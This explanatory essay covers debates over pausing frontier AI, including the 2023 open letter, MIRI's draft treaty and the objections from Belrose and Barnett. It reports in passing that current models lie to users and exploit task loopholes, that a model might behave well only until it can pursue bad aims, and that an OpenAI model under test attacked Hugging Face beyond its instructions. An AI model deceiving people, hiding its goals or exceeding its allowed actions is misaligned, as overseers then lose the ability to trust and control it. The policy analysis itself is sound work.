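# When a pause on frontier AI would lower the risk of catastrophe, and when it would raise it

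## What a pause is, and why a high risk estimate does not settle the case for one

A pause on frontier AI is a temporary stop to training models more capable than the best that already exist, usually with the existing models still in use. Its supporters want it because they fear a catastrophe, which here means an irreversible loss of human control over AI, or mass harm by people who misuse it. The idea reached the general public in March 2023 through an open letter. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* (2026) reports that by 30 November 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the companies that a pause would bind, were asking for limits on AI development. Many people who rate the danger as high still oppose a pause, and their position can be consistent because they expect the pause itself to go wrong.

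### What a developer does when it trains a frontier model

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability reached so far. Which models qualify changes over time. GPT-4 was a frontier model in March 2023, and in September 2026 OpenAI's most capable released model was GPT-6 Astra.

A frontier AI model consists of hundreds of billions or even trillions of numbers called weights. In pre-training, the longest and most expensive stage of training, the model predicts what comes next in a huge body of text, and an automatic procedure adjusts the weights to make later predictions slightly better. Further training teaches the model to follow instructions and carry out tasks. Running the finished model is called inference, and most pause proposals would not restrict it.

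Developers measure training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026), a proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), puts the training compute of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. A chip performing 10^15 operations per second would need about 127 years to do that much calculation, while ten thousand of them running perfectly would need less than five days. Frontier training therefore takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, and people who want to stop it tend to start by looking for the chips.

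Algorithmic progress means better methods that reach the same capability with less training compute, and it multiplies the effect of the chips. If a new method halves the compute that some capability needs, a run of 10^24 FLOP does what a run of 2 × 10^24 did before. A fixed legal cap on compute therefore allows more capable models as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and have inspectors monitor those between 10^22 and 10^24. They would also restrict research into better algorithms, because such research would weaken the cap.

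### Four ways in which pauses differ

Proposals for a "pause" can differ widely in who stops, what they stop doing, how long the pause lasts, and what ends it.

In a unilateral pause, one company or country pauses while others carry on. As a small example, Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* (2026) reported that Anthropic had decided to delay pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January. Scher and colleagues instead want a coalition led by the United States and China that would draw in other countries or suppress dangerous AI development there.

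Pauses differ just as much in what they stop. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) noted that Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues during its delay, so the company has held back one very large training run and little else. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, also wants Congress to bar developers, for 60 to 90 days, from using their latest models to train future ones. Under that rule, a new model could do other work but could not yet help build its successor. Krueger (2026), in *The midterms weren’t really about data centers*, would target the chips.

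A pause can end on a set date or when a condition is met. The blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* (2023), sorted that year's proposals partly along these lines. A "simple pause" ends after six months or so. A "surgical pause" starts just before dangerous AI arrives and lasts no longer than the number of months by which the leading developer or country is ahead of the next. A "regulatory pause" ends once governments have a working regulator for AI. A "total stop" has no planned end, though Alexander thought it might gain a few decades at most. There is also the conditional pause, a promise to stop only if a stated danger sign appears or a stated safeguard is missing, so a developer can make that promise and never stop.

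### The 2023 letter

When people argue about "the pause", they often still mean the one proposed in *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, a letter dated 22 March 2023 from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. The signatories asked every AI lab to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for "at least 6 months", in a public and verifiable pause that included "all key actors". If the labs could not arrange this quickly, the signatories wanted governments to "step in and institute a moratorium".

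They also proposed how to use the pause. Labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, with outside auditors checking them, to make any system that followed them "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Meanwhile, developers and policymakers would work to create new regulators, track large pools of computing power, establish liability for harm that AI causes, and secure public funding for safety research.

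Nine days later the institute answered critics in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (Future of Life Institute, 2023). It said it was not asking for a halt to AI research in general, or to the use of products already on the market. It suggested a threshold of training compute as one way to define "more powerful than GPT-4". It also conceded that the governance work would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". The letter sets six months as a minimum, but the principle behind it is a condition, that labs should build powerful systems only once people are confident that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable. Nobody seems to have expected to meet that condition in six months. The letter also demands that the pause be verifiable but, as Fortune (2023) pointed out, does not explain how anyone would verify it.

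The institute counted 27,565 signatures by 5 May, after some early trouble with false signatures. In the same week as the letter, the Center for Artificial Intelligence and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, asked the US Federal Trade Commission to stop new GPT releases. No leading developer announced the pause, and no government imposed one. Neither Amodei nor Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had signed. Amodei's later explanation, quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* (2026), was that the models of 2023 could not yet act coherently in the world or do much deceiving or hacking. AI ethics researchers, including Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, objected that the letter ignored the ways people were already misusing AI in favour of hypothetical future threats.

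### The debate of September 2023

Just as the six months would have ended, Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism hosted a debate on pausing AI on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to do the most good and often worry about AI. EA Forum's *AI Pause Debate (2023)* lists the posts. Nora Belrose argued that a pause would probably backfire. Holly Elmore, who was leading protests outside Meta's office in San Francisco, wanted campaigners to take the case to the public. David Manheim wanted a regulator for frontier models, and Matthew Barnett feared that a pause would never end. An anonymous researcher at a major AI lab argued for conditional pauses, while Rob Bensinger defended a total stop.

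Nobody defended the plain six-month pause, although many of the participants had signed the letter. Alexander attributed this to the letter being a compromise, which people had signed to show support for one of the positions on either side of it.

Manheim was surprised that some participants expected AI systems to be safe by default, so his claim that everyone involved thought AI was dangerous is a slight overstatement. He also noticed that people who were optimistic about alignment, the work of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend, opposed pausing. Estimates of the danger therefore did affect people's positions. But he concluded that the vast majority of the differences came from predictions and had little to do with values, and several people on opposite sides clearly thought AI was dangerous.

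One of the posts, "It's not obvious that getting dangerous AI later is better", is by Aaron Scher, the first author of the MIRI proposal for a worldwide halt.

### What later statements ask for

The Future of Life Institute launched a much shorter text on 22 October 2025 (*Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, Bloomberg Law, 2025). *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) gives it in full. The signatories want a prohibition on developing superintelligence, which the institute defines as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. They say governments should not lift it until scientists broadly agree that developers will do the work "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. The text contains no date, compute threshold or demand that anyone stop training today's kind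 of model. More than 50,000 people had signed when the Center for AI Safety described it in its newsletter, and they interpreted it differently. The computer scientist Stuart Russell said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", while another signatory, writing in Asia Times, called it an unequivocal call for a global ban.

*Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement signed by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei, asked the US government to support international work on the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development at the frontier. Pacing means slowing the growth of capability without stopping it. Gold's CNN report, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), overstated the request by saying that the staff had urged the government to slow development down. They wanted the means to slow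 it down later. Zvi Mowshowitz drew this distinction in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026) and thought it was what allowed so many people to sign. Some signatories still had misgivings. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good but preferred a planned approach to a panicked one, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* (2026).

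By September, Amodei (2026) was arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must improve their models more slowly and use the time well. He added that this did not mean halting training.

### One risk estimate, two conclusions

In 2023 Yoshua Bengio put the probability that AI turns out catastrophic at 20 percent. Amodei has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilisation at 10 to 25 percent. Scher and colleagues quote both figures. Bengio signed the 2023 letter and the 2025 statement, but Amodei, in a second essay on 30 November 2026, called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Lifland (2026) replied the next day, in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, that the best course was to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then negotiate with China.

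An invented case shows how this can happen without anyone making a mistake. Ines and Tom both put the risk of catastrophe at 20 percent if there is no pause. Both think a pause that every leading developer kept would cut the risk to 10 percent, because safety work would catch up. Both think a pause that some developers ignored would raise it to 25 percent, because the least careful developers would take the lead. They differ only on the chance that the pause would hold, which Ines puts at 80 percent and Tom at 20 percent.

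- Ines expects a risk of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 25 = 13 percent with a pause, so she should support it.
- Tom expects 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 25 = 22 percent, so he should oppose it.

With these numbers, a pause lowers the risk only if its chance of holding is better than one in three. More generally, if r is the risk without a pause, a is the risk with a pause that holds, and b is the risk with a pause that fails, then a pause lowers the risk only if its chance of holding exceeds (b − r) / (b − a).

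Suppose an alarming event doubles all three of their figures, to 40, 20 and 50 percent. The threshold is still one in three. Tom still opposes a pause, because he now expects a 44 percent risk of catastrophe with one and 40 percent without.

People who think extinction is nearly certain can favour a pause even if it has poor odds of holding, because a failed pause could add little to the risk. If the risk is already 90 percent, failure can add at most ten percentage points. Suppose a pause that held would halve that risk. It would then need only about an 18 percent chance of holding to be worthwhile, even if failure made catastrophe certain. Bengio and Amodei both put the risk between 10 and 25 percent, and in that range the estimate alone does not settle whether to pause.

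Alexander's own estimate is also about 20 percent, but he had another worry that the calculation above omits. He thought a world without advanced AI had a more than 50 percent chance of ending up dead or in severe decline within a century, most likely because of engineered pandemics. That made him wary of a very long stop, though he was willing to consider a short or regulatory one.

### The five questions

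Ines and Tom could have disagreed about any of the other numbers. Their odds that the pause holds depend on two questions. The first is enforcement, meaning whether anyone could detect a forbidden training run and stop it, and what would have to be given up to do so. *DealBook AGI panel* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety called for a pause on frontier training in November 2026, the entrepreneur Max Hodak replied that a ban would take "an exhaustive surveillance state". The second is compliance, meaning whether every leading developer, in China as well as the United States, would join and stay in.

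The 10 percent figure assumes that people use the time well. Safety researchers would need to learn things during the pause that they would not have learned anyway, and they may not be able to without newer models to study. The figure also assumes that capability would not jump when training resumes. But chips and untried methods may pile up during the pause, a stock known as compute overhang, and this could cause such a jump. In that case even a pause that everyone kept might leave the risk above 10 percent.

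Timing changes all of these numbers. A pause that starts too early may use up a lead and public patience before there is anything dangerous to study, while one that starts too late may come after the dangerous model has been trained. So Ines could be wrong about a pause this year and right about the same pause in two years.

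## The case for a global halt now

Advocates of a global halt think that no developer, however careful, knows how to build superintelligence safely, so any route that reaches it soon would end badly. In this section, "catastrophe" means the outcome they fear most, in which AI systems permanently take control from humanity and probably kill everyone.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, made this case in TIME on 29 March 2023, in response to the pause letter. He did not sign the letter because he thought it asked for too little, though he thought a six-month pause was better than none. He wanted an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies, and a cap on training compute that would fall as algorithms improved. After the release of ChatGPT, MIRI thought it "very unlikely" that alignment research would advance fast enough to prevent extinction.

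Campaigners have called for a pause in stronger and weaker forms. In October 2023, while the protest group PauseAI was organising an international demonstration, Greg Colbourn argued on the EA Forum for a global stop until experts agree that AI is safe. According to *MIRI Newsletter 125*, the organisers of a march in San Francisco on 21 March 2026 wanted the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI to promise to pause if every other major lab paused too.

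### The premises

The argument combines three claims about risk with three about what a halt can do. The claims about risk are:

1. Unless someone stops them, AI companies will probably build superintelligence soon.
2. Nobody knows how to make it pursue goals that are good for people, and nobody will find out in time.
3. A superintelligence with other goals would take over permanently, so nobody could learn from a first failure.

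The claims about a halt are:

4. The United States and China could make a halt hold everywhere.
5. Researchers could solve alignment if they had enough time, and a halt would give them enough.
6. Governments cannot safely leave the halt until later.

The evidence that nobody knows how to align a superintelligence comes mostly from today's models. Nobody can adjust a model's weights by hand to give it a particular goal. Despite developers' efforts, users can still get models to produce forbidden outputs, and models sometimes lie to users or exploit loopholes in their tasks. Scher and colleagues infer that if developers cannot solve these easier problems, they are unlikely to solve the harder ones that will appear only when a failure is beyond repair. This is good evidence that present methods are unreliable, but weaker evidence that no method will work in time. Scher and colleagues say that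 they are offering intuitions about the difficulty of alignment, not a full defence.

The case for a halt now also depends on timing. Some independent forecasters give median dates between 2028 and 2033 for AI automating AI research, and superhuman systems could follow within months or a few years. Yudkowsky pointed out that the field took more than 60 years to reach the capabilities of 2023, and thought that making superintelligence safe could easily take half as long. If both estimates are about right, researchers would need about 30 years to make superintelligence safe and would have perhaps ten.

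Companies hope to close that gap by having AI systems do the safety research. Scher and colleagues think this might work but would be an irresponsible gamble, because early systems may be too weak to solve the problem quickly and stronger ones may not be trustworthy until it is solved. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), their team had already judged the risk of the main alternatives unacceptable: light regulation like today's, one country taking control of AI development, and rival states holding each other back by threatening sabotage.

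### Why the halt cannot wait

Someone could accept all of this and still want developers to continue for now, so that people get the benefits, and stop just before AI becomes dangerous. MIRI was close to this position in May 2025. It wanted governments to first build an "off switch", meaning the technical and legal means to restrict AI development internationally, and to use it for a halt "at some point in the future". Six months later, Scher and colleagues argued against waiting.

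Proponents of a halt now want one mainly because no one can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, so a government that tries to stop at the last safe moment may miss it. They would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but settle for limiting training compute because developers and inspectors can count it before a run starts.

The other reason to halt now is that a dangerous model, once trained, can do harm through inference alone, which a limit on training does not prevent. The worst case is a model that can do AI research, because it could discover algorithms that need less compute and so undo the limits on chips. Governments would then have to check what every copy of the model was doing, which is much harder than checking whether anyone is training a new one. With the algorithms of 2025, training needs much faster connections between chips than inference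 does, so inspectors could prevent training by allowing only slow cables, but an existing model could still work on better algorithms.

Delaying a halt also gives chips time to spread and states time to build secret data centres, which Scher and colleagues think probably do not yet exist on a large scale.

These reasons show that nobody can safely aim for the last possible moment, but not that today is the best moment. They also put a time limit on MIRI's plan. In August 2025 the four writers thought existing models were not obviously capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence much through inference. By late 2026 Amodei was asking Congress to limit developers' use of their latest models in training new ones. If a model that can do much of AI research already exists, governments would need the intrusive controls on inference that MIRI hoped to avoid by acting early.

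### The agreement that MIRI drafted

Scher and colleagues published their draft treaty in November 2025 and presented a shorter version at a conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI in 2026. MIRI still supported the proposal in May 2026, when its *Summary* (2026) repeated that catastrophe is the most likely result if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods.

Under the draft, an Executive Council governs the agreement and decides by consensus. At first, its only members are the United States and China. A technical body runs inspections and can change the limits for 30 days in an emergency, though either country can veto its decisions. Signatories promise not to build superintelligence, which the draft defines as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The treaty presumes that anyone who breaks the training limits is trying to build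 it.

The proposed ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP is stricter than a freeze, because developers could not repeat some runs they have already done. DeepSeek-V3, a near-frontier model of 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. The proposal cites as a precedent the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which navies scrapped ships they already had. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train one further with more than 10^23 FLOP. Without that limit, developers could keep improving the 50 to 100 models that had already passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, many of which anyone can download.

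Before a training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer would hand over its training code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and the developer could use only techniques on an approved list. The technical body could grant exceptions for safety testing, medical technology and self-driving cars, even above 10^24 FLOP.

Anyone with more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, would have to keep them in a declared facility. The H100 is an AI chip made by Nvidia, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025, so hobbyists would rarely be affected. Owners would keep their chips and could run existing models on them while inspectors checked that nobody was using them for forbidden training. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory onwards, and countries outside the agreement would normally be unable to buy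 any. How far this monitoring could be trusted is a question about enforcement. The draft's plan for finding the chips starts with the largest clusters:

| Cluster size, in H100s | Time to complete a run of 10^24 FLOP | When authorities should have registered it |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | about 3 hours | day 1 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | day 100 |
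| 16 | 2 years | year 2 |

The plan roughly matches the time a cluster of each size would need to break the limit. Its last row conflicts with the treaty text, which gives countries 120 days to find every cluster above 16 chips. It also leaves almost no margin, because a forbidden run started on a small cluster on the first day could be nearly finished when the authorities found it.

### Why it restricts research as well

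A ban on large training runs would not work for long by itself, because the compute needed to reach a given capability has fallen about threefold a year. At that rate, in a little over four years a developer could do with 10^22 FLOP what takes 10^24 today. Sixteen H100s, which the agreement would leave unmonitored, could perform 10^22 FLOP in about a week. A December 2025 MIRI analysis suggests that compute needs may fall as much as 60-fold a year for developers catching up with an existing capability, in which case the same hundredfold saving would take less than 14 months. Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven on its own.

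Scher and colleagues would restrict research into more efficient training, training spread over many small sites, other routes to general AI, and better AI chips. Their treaty would ban some of this research and have governments monitor the rest. The ban would also cover funding, teaching and publishing the prohibited research. Work on specific applications, such as drug discovery, would stay legal as long as it did not advance general capabilities. Governments would interview researchers, track where they worked, and place auditors in organisations that used to do AI research. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical, which makes such tracking conceivable. They acknowledge that it would be far less likely to catch a handful of people pursuing a new approach on ordinary computers.

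A country that broke the rules would first face diplomacy and sanctions. As a last resort, others could sabotage its systems, seize its chips or bomb its data centres, and signatories would agree not to retaliate if the attack was proportionate. The same would apply to countries that never signed. A country could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips.

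### How the halt would begin and end

The political will for a halt did not exist when Scher and colleagues wrote, so they sketched a route in six stages, which they offer as an illustration and do not recommend. In the first stage, the United States and China would make a joint declaration, monitor AI developments and start work on verification. In the second, they would exchange confidential reports on their most consequential AI systems and warn each other of large training runs. In the third, they would negotiate limits and test ways of checking them. The halt would take effect in the fourth stage. Work on alignment and other problems would follow in the fifth, and superintelligence would be built in the sixth.

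This route is hard to reconcile with the argument against waiting, because developers could train whatever they liked during the first three stages, and the draft gives no dates for them. The route's main advantage is that governments could start without agreeing that extinction is likely.

The four would lift the restrictions once alignment researchers had a years-long record of solving the problems they set out to solve, and experts agreed that their methods would work on superintelligence. They would also want strong controls against misuse and a single cautious, internationally monitored project to build it. They accept that this could take decades. They think a halt of about five years might cut the risk substantially but might not be enough.

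The treaty has unlimited duration and makes none of these conditions binding. The Executive Council would have to agree on any amendment, so either the United States or China could keep the halt going after the other wanted to end it. This will concern people who fear permanent controls on AI, but it also protects the halt if one government loses patience.

### The costs its supporters accept

Scher and colleagues concede that a halt would give up the American lead and the benefits of more capable AI, that it would hurt the AI industry and financial markets, and that inspectors could leak sensitive information. They also accept that governments could abuse powers to centralise chips and track researchers, but think the present course is more dangerous because it could leave one to ten people in control of a superintelligence. They call restricting research "normally a bad idea" and defend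 it only because they see no other way to stop algorithms from improving.

They also accept that a halt must cover the whole world, which is a demanding condition. If only the United States stopped, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but let others carry on, the next developer might catch up in a couple of years.

In the addenda to his TIME article, Yudkowsky was more explicit about force, writing that an effective treaty might mean sanctions that starve families or a war that kills people. He had called for a willingness to bomb a data centre in a country outside the agreement, even if that country threatened nuclear retaliation. He had not called for a nuclear first strike, though some readers thought he had. He did not expect governments to adopt his plan, and he thought a plan that required every country to sign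 voluntarily would be impossible.

### When a halt would be worse than none

If the claims about risk are right, most of the ways a halt could fail would make it useless but not harmful. If a secret project builds superintelligence during the halt, or alignment turns out to be too hard, the world reaches the outcome MIRI expects without a halt, but some years later and after making the sacrifices the halt required.

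If a careful developer has a reasonable chance of building superintelligence safely, a halt that stops careful developers but misses a reckless one makes catastrophe more likely. An incomplete halt does this harm only if both of these MIRI claims are wrong: that care cannot help with present methods, and that a halt can cover everyone. MIRI's case therefore withstands this objection best in its most pessimistic form, which holds that no amount of care would help.

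This is a problem for the version of the argument that Scher and colleagues offer to less worried readers, which is that even a 10 percent chance of extinction justifies a halt because nobody would accept anything like that risk from a nuclear plant. Someone who puts the risk at 10 percent thinks the present course has a 90 percent chance of avoiding extinction, and may well think that careful developers are part of the reason. The comparison also leaves out the effect of a refusal, because turning down a nuclear plant does not usually lead to a worse-run one being built.

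If the risk of extinction is much lower, the ordinary harms of a halt decide whether it is justified. In a discussion of Yudkowsky's article *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* on the forum LessWrong, one critic put the risk at about 1 percent and feared that a ban could cause between 100 million and a billion deaths by delaying life-extending medicine. Another participant replied that 1 percent of eight billion people is 80 million, enough to justify decades of safety research. That supports the research better than it supports a ban. On the critic's figures, and counting only people alive now, a halt would have to cut the risk of extinction by between 1.25 and 12.5 percentage points to save as many lives as it lost. However, the critic's death toll is highly speculative, and counting future generations would favour the halt much more.

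Enforcing a halt could also cause a disaster. A reader in the EA Forum discussion of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* thought that Yudkowsky's plan made sense if doom was more than 99 percent likely but was "absolutely insane" below 20 percent, because bombing Chinese data centres could start a nuclear war. If a halt would halve the risk of an AI catastrophe, and a nuclear war would be equally bad, then at a 99 percent risk from AI the halt would be worth up to about 49 percentage points of added war risk. The limit would be 10 points at a 20 percent risk from AI, and half a point at 1 percent.

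In MIRI's draft, China is a founding member and would help enforce the halt, so the war that this reader feared would be much less likely. MIRI has collected statements by Chinese officials and others to show that China has been willing to discuss global AI governance since at least 2017. But Scher and colleagues judged in 2025 that neither government was worried enough to agree to a halt. Even if China joined, the threat of force would still have to deter Russia, a nuclear power that Yudkowsky gave as an example of a country that might refuse to join.

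## The case that a pause would raise the risk

Belrose (2023), an AI researcher, objected to pausing itself in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, whereas the EA Forum reader who feared a nuclear war objected to how Yudkowsky wanted to enforce a halt. Belrose was mainly concerned about AI systems escaping human control, which supporters of a halt also fear. Since governments do not pause most new technologies, she thought anyone who wants them to pause this one should have to show that a pause would clearly help.

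She doubted that anyone could, for two reasons. She thought governments would probably never agree on a worldwide pause, and that a partial one would make catastrophe more likely. If they did agree, she thought enforcing the pause would create a serious risk of permanent tyranny, which she also counted as an existential catastrophe. She called her opposition "disjunctive" because either reason would be enough.

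### Learning from real systems

Engineers rarely get a complex system right at the first attempt, so they test it, change it and test it again. Belrose thinks alignment depends on the same loop, and that a pause would break it by leaving researchers with nothing newer to test than existing models, the strongest of which was GPT-4 when she wrote. She also doubts that anyone could freeze capability while continuing safety work, because the training methods that turned raw language models into well-behaved assistants also made them more useful.

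She was optimistic about how well the loop works for AI. Developers can read and change every weight in a model, whereas parents and dog trainers cannot see inside the brain and must rely on examples, rewards and punishments. Gradient descent, the automatic procedure that adjusts the weights during training, makes the small changes that most improve the model's score. Belrose concluded that a model could hardly keep a secret plan to kill people through this process, because the plan would not help it please its human raters and training tends to favour the simplest model that scores well.

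That holds only if bad aims lower a model's score in training. A model that behaved well only until it could pursue bad aims would score as well as an honest one. The argument would then depend on the honest model being simpler, which Belrose assumed but did not show.

Belrose drew her historical evidence from the years before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, when alignment researchers had no general-purpose AI to study. They wrote theory, argued about philosophy and ran toy experiments instead. MIRI led much of this work and later admitted that it had failed. Belrose expected a pause to bring back those conditions, with plausible mistakes becoming orthodoxy because no experiment could correct them. But researchers in a pause would still have the strong models built before it, which researchers before 2020 lacked. MIRI's failure is also what one would expect if alignment is as hard as MIRI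 believes.

Her view of the models themselves has held up less well. In 2023 she found it hard to imagine how GPT-4 could be much more aligned. People could trick it into giving harmful answers, but she attributed this to gullibility, which well-meaning humans share. But GPT-4 mostly answered questions, while the models of 2026 carry out long tasks by themselves. Londoño (2026) defends continued development in *Senator Sanders’ Call for an AI Pause Conflates Different Issues*, but accepts that an OpenAI model under test attacked the AI company Hugging Face in a way its testers had not intended.

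Belrose's argument about feedback fails if researchers can learn most of what they need from the models that exist when a pause begins. This is more plausible now than when GPT-4 was the best model.

### A pause that covers only some countries

Belrose argued that a pause should be judged by the policy governments would actually adopt, which she expected to bind the United States and some of its allies. Any country that refused to sign a pause agreement, or signed and cheated, could gain enormous wealth and military power. She thought the race to build the atomic bomb was a better guide than the ban on chemical weapons, because AI would be far more useful than those weapons.

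She listed ten likely consequences of a partial pause. Illegal labs would open in the pausing countries and use chips abroad by remote access. The researchers who cared least about safety would take remote jobs with foreign labs, while foreign governments courted investment. Lawful labs would look for loopholes, such as a model with fewer parameters than GPT-4 that used them more efficiently. Safety researchers would need official permission for experiments that might also improve capability, which would slow them down the way drug regulation slows medical research. Pausing countries might be tempted to attack countries that continued. As those countries caught up, the pressure to lift the pause would grow, so the pause would probably end hastily.

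She feared a rushed end to a pause because she thinks nearly all the risk of losing control comes from sudden jumps in capability. When each model is only a little stronger than the last, developers can use older, thoroughly tested models to help align the new one. After a jump, the new model may be too far ahead of any model they trust. She expected progress to stay gradual without interference, since each extra unit of compute adds less capability than the one before. She expected a pause to end in a jump because chips would keep improving while training was paused.

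This warning fails if the jump would be small, or if progress would be sudden even without a pause. The second condition looks more likely now than in 2023, because developers have started using their models for AI research, a practice Amodei wants Congress to limit.

Manheim complained that Belrose was attacking a straw man, a pause in which a few countries stop for a while and then carry on as before. He wanted governments to start monitoring compute, apply existing law to AI, build an international regime, and restrict the most dangerous systems on the way to a global moratorium. Belrose replied that calling a partial pause a first step does not mean it will lead to a global one. Manheim answered that even treaties that miss their goals seldom backfire, and that he could think of few that had.

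Campaigners have since made their demands less open to this objection. At a march in San Francisco in July 2026, the organisers asked labs to promise to pause if every other major lab did, as the organisers of the March event had (Sloan 2026, *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*). Such a promise cannot produce a partial pause if companies keep it. But Belrose was predicting what politicians would do under pressure from campaigners, who do not write the law. Her prediction is wrong if governments that cannot get a worldwide pause would choose to have none.

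Countries could also sign a treaty to pause and secretly break it. An anonymous commenter on Astral Codex Ten imagined the United States and China both doing this in classified programmes. Safety researchers outside those programmes would be left studying the last public models, which would look less and less like the ones governments were building. This is a guess, but it shows how Belrose's worry about feedback could apply even to a pause that every country had signed.

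### If every government kept to it

Belrose's objection to a successful global pause rests mostly on a guess about how likely it is to lead to tyranny. In the discussion below her essay, she put that chance at roughly 30 to 40 percent, and the risk from a failure of alignment at only 1 to 2 percent. If tyranny is as bad as losing control of AI, then on those figures even a pause that removed all the risk from AI would do far more harm than good. It would still do more harm than good if the risk from AI were 20 percent, as Bengio estimates, and a pause could halve it. The pause would then remove 10 points of risk from AI and add at least 30 points of risk from tyranny.

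So her case against a successful pause depends on her high estimate of the risk of tyranny, not on her low estimate of the risk from AI. She offered no data for the tyranny estimate. She reasoned that an ordinary treaty with inspectors might conceivably be enough, but that enforcement would very likely require some form of global government. Manheim pointed out that people had raised the same fear about controlling nuclear weapons, and that arms treaties had mostly contained those weapons without producing a world dictatorship. If inspectors with limited powers can keep AI paused, her objection fails.

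MIRI's draft treaty came two years later, and its worldwide reach and limits on research address several of Belrose's complaints about weak pauses. But those limits depend on tracking researchers and controlling what they publish. Closing the loopholes in a pause gives its enforcers more power, so supporters of a halt will find it harder to answer both of her objections than either one alone.

### A pause that never ends

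Barnett (2023), in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, thought a long pause more likely than its supporters realised. He gave a 10 to 50 percent chance that legal restrictions with no fixed end date would delay advanced AI by more than ten years. He argued against a long pause but was unsure whether a brief one would do good or harm.

Some past moratoriums ended quickly, while others led to lasting restrictions. Scientists soon dropped their 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research, which involves splicing genes from different organisms. The 1958 moratorium on nuclear tests above ground became a treaty in 1963. In 2011, after the Fukushima accident, Germany announced a three-month moratorium on nuclear energy that became part of a plan to close all its plants. A government can also effectively ban something without outlawing it. Building a nuclear plant in the United States has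 remained legal, but the country's nuclear capacity has barely grown since 1990, partly because regulators can keep adding requirements.

Barnett expected a pause on AI to last because nobody knows how to prove that a system is safe if it might be hiding its intentions. If companies had to prove this before releasing a model, he doubted that they could do so even within decades. Governments would also fear a jump in capability when they lifted the pause, and that fear would grow the longer they waited. People worried about their jobs would also have reasons to keep the pause. A reader of Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson's blog, pointed out that a global pause would leave no country outside it to show what is lost by waiting.

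A longer pause would need more force to maintain. The price of computation has halved every two to three years since 1945, so even a ban that raised the cost of chips by 1,000 percent might delay AI by only a decade. Barnett thought people might eventually train human-level AI with about 10^24 FLOP, an amount of computation that cost around $1 million in 2023 and is the ceiling in MIRI's draft. Better algorithms come from small experiments and published papers, so stopping their development would mean policing what people say. Governments cannot even eliminate tax havens, and a country that defected from an AI ban might gain far more than a tax haven does. Barnett concluded, with some uncertainty, that only a global police state could delay AI by more than a few decades.

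He thought this would be a catastrophe in its own right, even if governments later lifted the pause. East Germans were still voting differently from West Germans decades after reunification, and he feared that a totalitarian culture could outlast its purpose in the same way. In the extreme case, which he did not find particularly plausible, a very stable regime might come to see stagnation as natural and never allow AI, until some other disaster ended civilisation.

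Barnett accepted that losing the world to AI would be worse than a police state, and that the choice might change if catastrophe were clearly imminent. In 2023 he saw no firm evidence of that from real systems, and he noted that GPT-4 seemed to understand human morality about as well as an ordinary adult. The attack on Hugging Face is evidence from a real system, though exceeding instructions in a test is not the same as trying to take over the world.

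One commenter replied that people and states would almost certainly give up a pause before accepting totalitarian rule. Barnett answered that about 26 percent of the world's population already lives in closed autocracies. Still, the police state he describes would arise only if governments were determined enough to keep a pause going for generations and could not do it by ordinary means.

### The reply from nuclear power

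Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher who had studied technologies that societies chose not to pursue, thought ordinary means would often be enough to hold back a technology. His example in AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, published a month after the debate, was American nuclear power. No plant begun after 1978 was finished until 2023, because a regulator kept tightening its rules until new plants cost too much. The rest of the economy went on growing. Heninger imagined that someone told in 1978 about the coming gap might have guessed at a nuclear war, an economic collapse or a police state.

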